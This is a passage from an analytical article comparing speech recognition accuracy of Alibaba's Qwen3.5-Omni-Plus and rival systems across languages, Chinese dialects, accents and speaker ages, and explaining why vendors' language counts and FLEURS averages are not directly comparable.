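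| Chirp 3 (Google) | 22.4 | 38.2 | 17.2 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 27.0 | 36.2 | 21.0 | 70.4 |
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 22.1 | 41.1 | 21.9 | 56.1 |
| Whisper Large v3 (OpenAI) | 29.6 | 57.9 | 16.3 | 60.5 |
| Omnilingual ASR 3B (Meta) | 41.1 | 44.1 | 41.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-Transcribe (OpenAI) | 41.8 | 50.5 | 39.9 | 62.2 |

Plus has the lowest average in Arabic and accented English, and the second lowest in the other two groups, behind Alibaba's live recogniser. This broadly agrees with the Qwen team's ranking. Plus beats Gemini 3 Flash in all 14 languages and regional forms except Algerian Arabic.

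Error rates are far higher on YouTube speech than on the read sentences in FLEURS. In Indonesian, Plus's error rate rises from 1.6% on FLEURS to 18.05% on YouTube, or from about 5 mistakes per 300-word page to 54. The rate rises from 1.7% to 13.10% in Korean, from 1.9% to 27.36% in Japanese and from 2.7% to 28.78% in Malay. Error rates for interviews will probably be closer to the YouTube figures.

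Plus's error rate varies most within Arabic. It gets 13.76% of the words wrong in the Syrian recordings, 37.12% in the Egyptian and 51.34% in the Moroccan. Alibaba lists Arabic as a single language, so a Moroccan customer can't tell from the list that half the words in a transcript may be wrong. No other system does better on Moroccan Arabic, though Gemini 3 Flash comes within a percentage point. It seems odd that GPT-4o-Transcribe has the lowest error rate of any system on the Arabic of the United Arab Emirates, 26.26%, but one of the higher rates for most of the other countries.

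The Arabic results also show that a FLEURS score can be a poor predictor of accuracy on other speech. Tu and colleagues ran most of the systems, though not Plus, on FLEURS as well. Meta's recogniser had the lowest Arabic error rate there, 7.78%. On Egyptian YouTube speech its error rate was 52.37%, and six other systems had lower rates.

Their FLEURS results support the Qwen team's figures for GPT-4o-Transcribe in two languages. They measured error rates of 4.43% in Malay and 7.27% in Filipino, and the Qwen team had reported 4.1% and 7.3%. The Qwen team doesn't seem to have put GPT-4o-Transcribe at a disadvantage, at least in these languages.

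### Dialects, accents, age and technical terms

The Qwen team published no separate scores for Chinese dialects outside Mandarin except Cantonese. *GigaSpeechBench* fills part of that gap:

| Character error rate (%) | Plus | Fun-ASR-Realtime | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese (Yue) | 7.94 | 6.13 | 24.39 |
| Xiang | 21.52 | 19.92 | 116.02 |
| Jin | 24.19 | 22.83 | 61.23 |
| Wu | 24.64 | 16.96 | 72.35 |
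| Min | 39.85 | 27.72 | 74.87 |
| Gan | 45.18 | 43.20 | 73.42 |

Plus makes far fewer errors than the American systems here, as in Alibaba's own tables, but its error rates are much higher than the 3.46% it reached on KeSpeech, where people mostly read standard Mandarin. It could get nearly half the characters wrong for someone from Nanchang, where people speak Gan.

Some of these errors are differences in spelling. Tu and colleagues note that several dialects have no agreed written form, so annotators often chose characters by sound and a recogniser may reasonably choose others. For Min, the reference is a Mandarin translation, so a faithful transcript of the Min words would be scored as mostly wrong. The error rates are better for comparing systems than for estimating how much of a conversation each one transcribed correctly.

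In English, Plus has an error rate of 7.21% for Indian speakers and 24.27% for Scottish speakers. Scottish English is hard for every system in the test, and none has an error rate below 23.68% on it. Whisper Large v3, released in 2023, is only about two points behind Plus on average across the six accents.

Results also vary with the speaker's age. In Chinese, Plus has the lowest error rates of any system for children (9.30%) and older adults (9.13%). In English, its error rates for these groups are 19.89% and 15.01%, and several other recognisers do slightly better.

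Tu and colleagues also measured errors on names and technical terms alone, in 12 subject areas. In English, Plus gets 12.31% of medical terms wrong, or about one in eight, and 25.83% of artificial intelligence terms. It has the lowest English error rate in seven of the 12 areas. In Chinese, it comes second to Fun-ASR-Realtime in all 12.

Plus and Gemini 3 Flash are nearly tied in speech translation. When translating 11 of the languages and regional forms into Chinese, Plus averages a BLEU score of 31.80 and Gemini 3 Flash averages 32.07. This agrees with the Qwen team's results on FLEURS, where both models scored 38.9.

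### Following a conversation in ten languages

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), from Nankai University and Alibaba, goes beyond transcription accuracy and tests whether models remember earlier details, keep to instructions and notice when a speaker changes their mind. For example, a speaker might ask for five sticks of butter, then ten, then five again. The test has 354 conversations in ten languages. A model passes a conversation only if another AI model judges that its answer meets every criterion.

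| Conversations passed, average of ten languages (%) | User's turns as text | User's turns as speech |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Doubao Seed Lite (ByteDance) | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 64.0 | 32.4 |

Qwen3.5-Omni scores only two points lower when the test is given as speech instead of text. Speech recognition therefore explains little of its low score, since it also fails most of the written test. By contrast, Meta's Muse Spark has the best score on text and the worst on speech.

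Qwen3.5-Omni's scores vary less between languages than in the transcription tests, from 42.9% in English to 33.6% in Vietnamese. Its score also drops the most in Vietnamese, by 6.8 points, when the test uses speech instead of text. The comparison between languages isn't quite even, because the English recordings are of real people and the other nine languages use synthetic voices. Clean synthetic speech may have been easier to understand than speech with noise and accents.

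### Languages and conditions still unchecked

*GigaSpeechBench* has transcription scores for 11 of the 74 languages on Alibaba's recognition list: Arabic, Cantonese, Chinese, English, Filipino, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. It has none for the other 63, which include every South Asian and African language on the list and every European language except English. The conversation test adds Spanish, French, Russian, German and Italian, and the long-audio test by Yang and colleagues covers 16 languages, but both score answers rather than transcripts. The Qwen team's FLEURS results are the main evidence for most of the 63, including Bengali, Swahili and Ukrainian, but they leave out some languages, such as Tamil, Telugu and Georgian.

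Better tests exist for some of these languages, but they were run on other systems. *Vimarsha* (2026) covers 22 Indian languages with about 100 hours of speech, much of it noisy. It accepts several spellings of a word where usage varies, about 1.5 on average. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) tests Hindi using three independent transcripts of every recording. Either method could show whether Plus's weak Hindi score comes from misheard words or only from spelling. *Vimarsha* tested ten systems, including Gemini 3 Pro but not Qwen3.5-Omni.

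*PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems with multiple-choice questions about spoken passages in 110 language varieties. Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-Omni answered 84.9% correctly in ten major languages but only 40.2% in the 81 less common varieties, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.6%. Guessing would give about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni's scores can't be applied to Qwen3.5-Omni, which trained on far more languages, but they show how wide the gap can be between a model's major languages and the rest.

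The closest evidence on speech that mixes two languages also comes from an earlier model. *CoSE-E* (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni, the direct predecessor of Qwen3.5-Omni, on business speech. Qwen3-Omni's word error rate was 4.0% in mixed Chinese and English, compared with 7.3% for ElevenLabs Scribe v2. In Spanish, French, Canadian French and German mixed with English, its rates were 4.2% to 7.1%, and Scribe v2 did better in all four. Qwen3.5-Omni should do at least as well as Qwen3-Omni, but that is a guess.

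凤凰网's *阿里Qwen-Audio-3.0语音模型上线* (2026) reports that Alibaba came first for speech recognition, speech synthesis and live conversation in the July rankings from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models. The winners were three specialised Qwen-Audio-3.0 models, so these results don't measure Qwen3.5-Omni.

The news site Decrypt briefly tried Qwen3.5-Omni in Spanish, Portuguese and English. A few exchanges can show that the service works in a language, but not how often it makes mistakes.

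### What rival language counts mean

Speech companies publish very different language counts, and they don't all count the same thing.

| System | Date | Languages | What the count covers | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | September 2022 | 97 | Languages in the training data | OpenAI's API documentation lists only languages with a WER below 50% |
| Omnilingual ASR | November 2025 | more than 1,600 | Languages with transcribed speech in the training data | CER below 10% in 78% of the languages |
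| Qwen3.5-Omni | March 2026 | 74, plus 39 Chinese dialects | Speech the model accepts | 6.6% average on 60 FLEURS languages |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | August 2026 | more than 85 | Languages Google offers for transcription | 5.04% average on a selection of FLEURS languages |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | September 2026 | 74, plus 39 Chinese dialects | Speech the model accepts | 9.3% average on the same 60 FLEURS languages |
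| Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR | September 2026 | 30, plus 16 Chinese dialects | Languages and dialects offered for transcription | 3.85% average on nine FLEURS languages |

Whisper's training data covered English and 96 other languages, some with very little speech. OpenAI later set a threshold for the languages it lists in its API documentation, but it is low enough that all 60 languages in the Qwen team's FLEURS test would easily qualify.

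Meta's Omnilingual ASR covers more than 20 times as many languages as Alibaba lists. Meta reports the share of languages that reach a certain accuracy level, which is more informative than a single average. That share implies that the system misses the level in more than 300 languages. Tu and colleagues tested a mid-sized version of Meta's system, and Plus made fewer errors in all 14 languages and regional forms. Plus is the better choice for Japanese or Indonesian speakers, but Meta's wider coverage matters more for speakers of Hausa or Amharic, which Alibaba doesn't list, since even a flawed transcript may be useful.

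*Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, 2026) introduced a dedicated transcription model from Google on 26 August. Google's count of more than 85 languages should be compared with Alibaba's 74 rather than its 113, which counts regional forms separately, unless Google's count does too.

### Why FLEURS averages can't be ranked

Google's 5.04% for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and the 6.6% for Plus are average error rates over different sets of languages, and the choice of languages can easily produce a gap of this size. Without its eight worst languages, all but one of them South Asian, Plus would average about 5.0% over the other 52.

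The choice of languages can also reverse a ranking. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives average error rates across 60 languages of 7.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.4% for GPT-4o-Transcribe. On the nine languages in the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*, Gemini has 4.59% and GPT-4o-Transcribe 3.95%. GPT-4o-Transcribe does well in widely spoken languages and badly in some smaller ones, so a shorter list of languages lowers its average error rate more than Gemini's.

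A fair comparison uses only the set of languages C that both systems were tested in. With a and b for the two systems' error rates in each language, and n for the number of languages in C, the average difference is

D = (1 / n) × Σ (a − b)

The recordings and scoring rules must match too. Google's average alone doesn't provide any of this.

*Qwen3.8-Omni*, the Qwen team's September report on the successor, gives Plus an average of 7.2% on the same 60 languages, instead of 6.6%. On the WenetSpeech meeting recordings, Plus's figure fell from 5.84% to 4.8%. The team may have changed its instructions or scoring rules, or the service may have changed. By the rounded averages, Plus led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.7 points in April, only slightly more than the unexplained 0.6-point change in Plus's own 60-language average.

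### Qwen3.8-Omni and the same language lists

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash in September 2026, less than six months after Qwen3.5-Omni. The newer model's report gives the same lists of languages for speech input and speech output. Gujarati is still missing, although the Qwen team again tested the model in it. Only the version for live conversation, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, can generate speech.

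According to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026), Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash has a context window of one million tokens, about four times that of Qwen3.5-Omni, and an input price as low as 0.8 yuan per million tokens. At 6.25 tokens per second, a million tokens would hold about 44 hours of audio. But the service still accepts no more than three hours, according to Alibaba Cloud, so customers can't use most of the context window for a single recording. The video limit has risen from one hour to two.

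For plain transcription, the newer model isn't an upgrade on Plus:

| | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS recognition, 60 languages: error rate (%) | 9.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| FLEURS translation, 60 languages: BLEU | 31.8 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Long multilingual recordings: error rate (%) | 9.27 | 6.89 | 12.87 |
| AliMeeting, words and speakers: error rate (%) | 17.2 | 89.6 | 53.1 |

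Comparing a Flash model with a Plus model isn't quite fair. The older Flash had an error rate of 10.8% on the same FLEURS languages, so the new Flash has probably improved on it.

The last row counts a word as wrong if the model assigns it to the wrong speaker. Plus transcribes other Chinese meetings well, so its 89.6% error rate comes mainly from failing to separate the speakers. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash is the obvious choice for minutes of a Chinese meeting. Plus may still make fewer mistakes with a single speaker in a less common language.

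### Live translation and Qwen-Audio-3.1

Alibaba's live translation model, Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate-Flash-Realtime, translates speech while the speaker is still talking, with a delay as short as 2.3 seconds. It covers 60 languages. It can speak its translations in the same 29 languages as Qwen3.5-Omni and provides only text in the other 31, including Cantonese, which an older translation model could speak. The live model also speaks Shanghainese, which neither Qwen3.5-Omni nor its successor does.

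The translation service's 60 languages are exactly the 60 in the Qwen team's FLEURS test. The team may have tested the languages planned for a translation product, which would explain why the test includes Asturian but not Tamil or Telugu. It is still unclear why Asturian was chosen for the product.

DoNews' *千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型* (2026) dates Qwen-Audio-3.1, a family of specialised speech models, to 23 September. The Qwen-Audio-3.1 recogniser covers far fewer languages and dialects than Qwen3.5-Omni, but its average error rate on the seven Asian languages from *GigaSpeechBench* is 15.09%, compared with 19.8% for Plus in the test by Tu and colleagues. Its rate is lower in all seven languages. The two teams ran their tests separately, and their figures for GPT-4o-Transcribe differ by almost nine percentage points in Korean, so only the larger gaps are convincing, such as the one in Thai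 (7.75% against 15.10%).

On FLEURS, however, Plus has the lower error rate. Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR averages 3.85% on its nine languages, while Plus's published rates for the same nine average 2.4%. Choosing Plus based on FLEURS alone might therefore result in worse transcripts of real conversations.

The specialised recogniser also made fewer errors than its commercial rivals in Alibaba's internal test of 16 difficult dialects. Its average character error rate was 10.38%, compared with 17.13% for Tencent's recogniser and 20.23% for ByteDance's. On Wenzhou speech its rate was 19.21%, while both rivals' rates were above 64%. However, Alibaba chose the recordings, and neither rival officially lists Wenzhou speech as supported. The Qwen team does list it for Qwen3.5-Omni but has published no such figure for that model.
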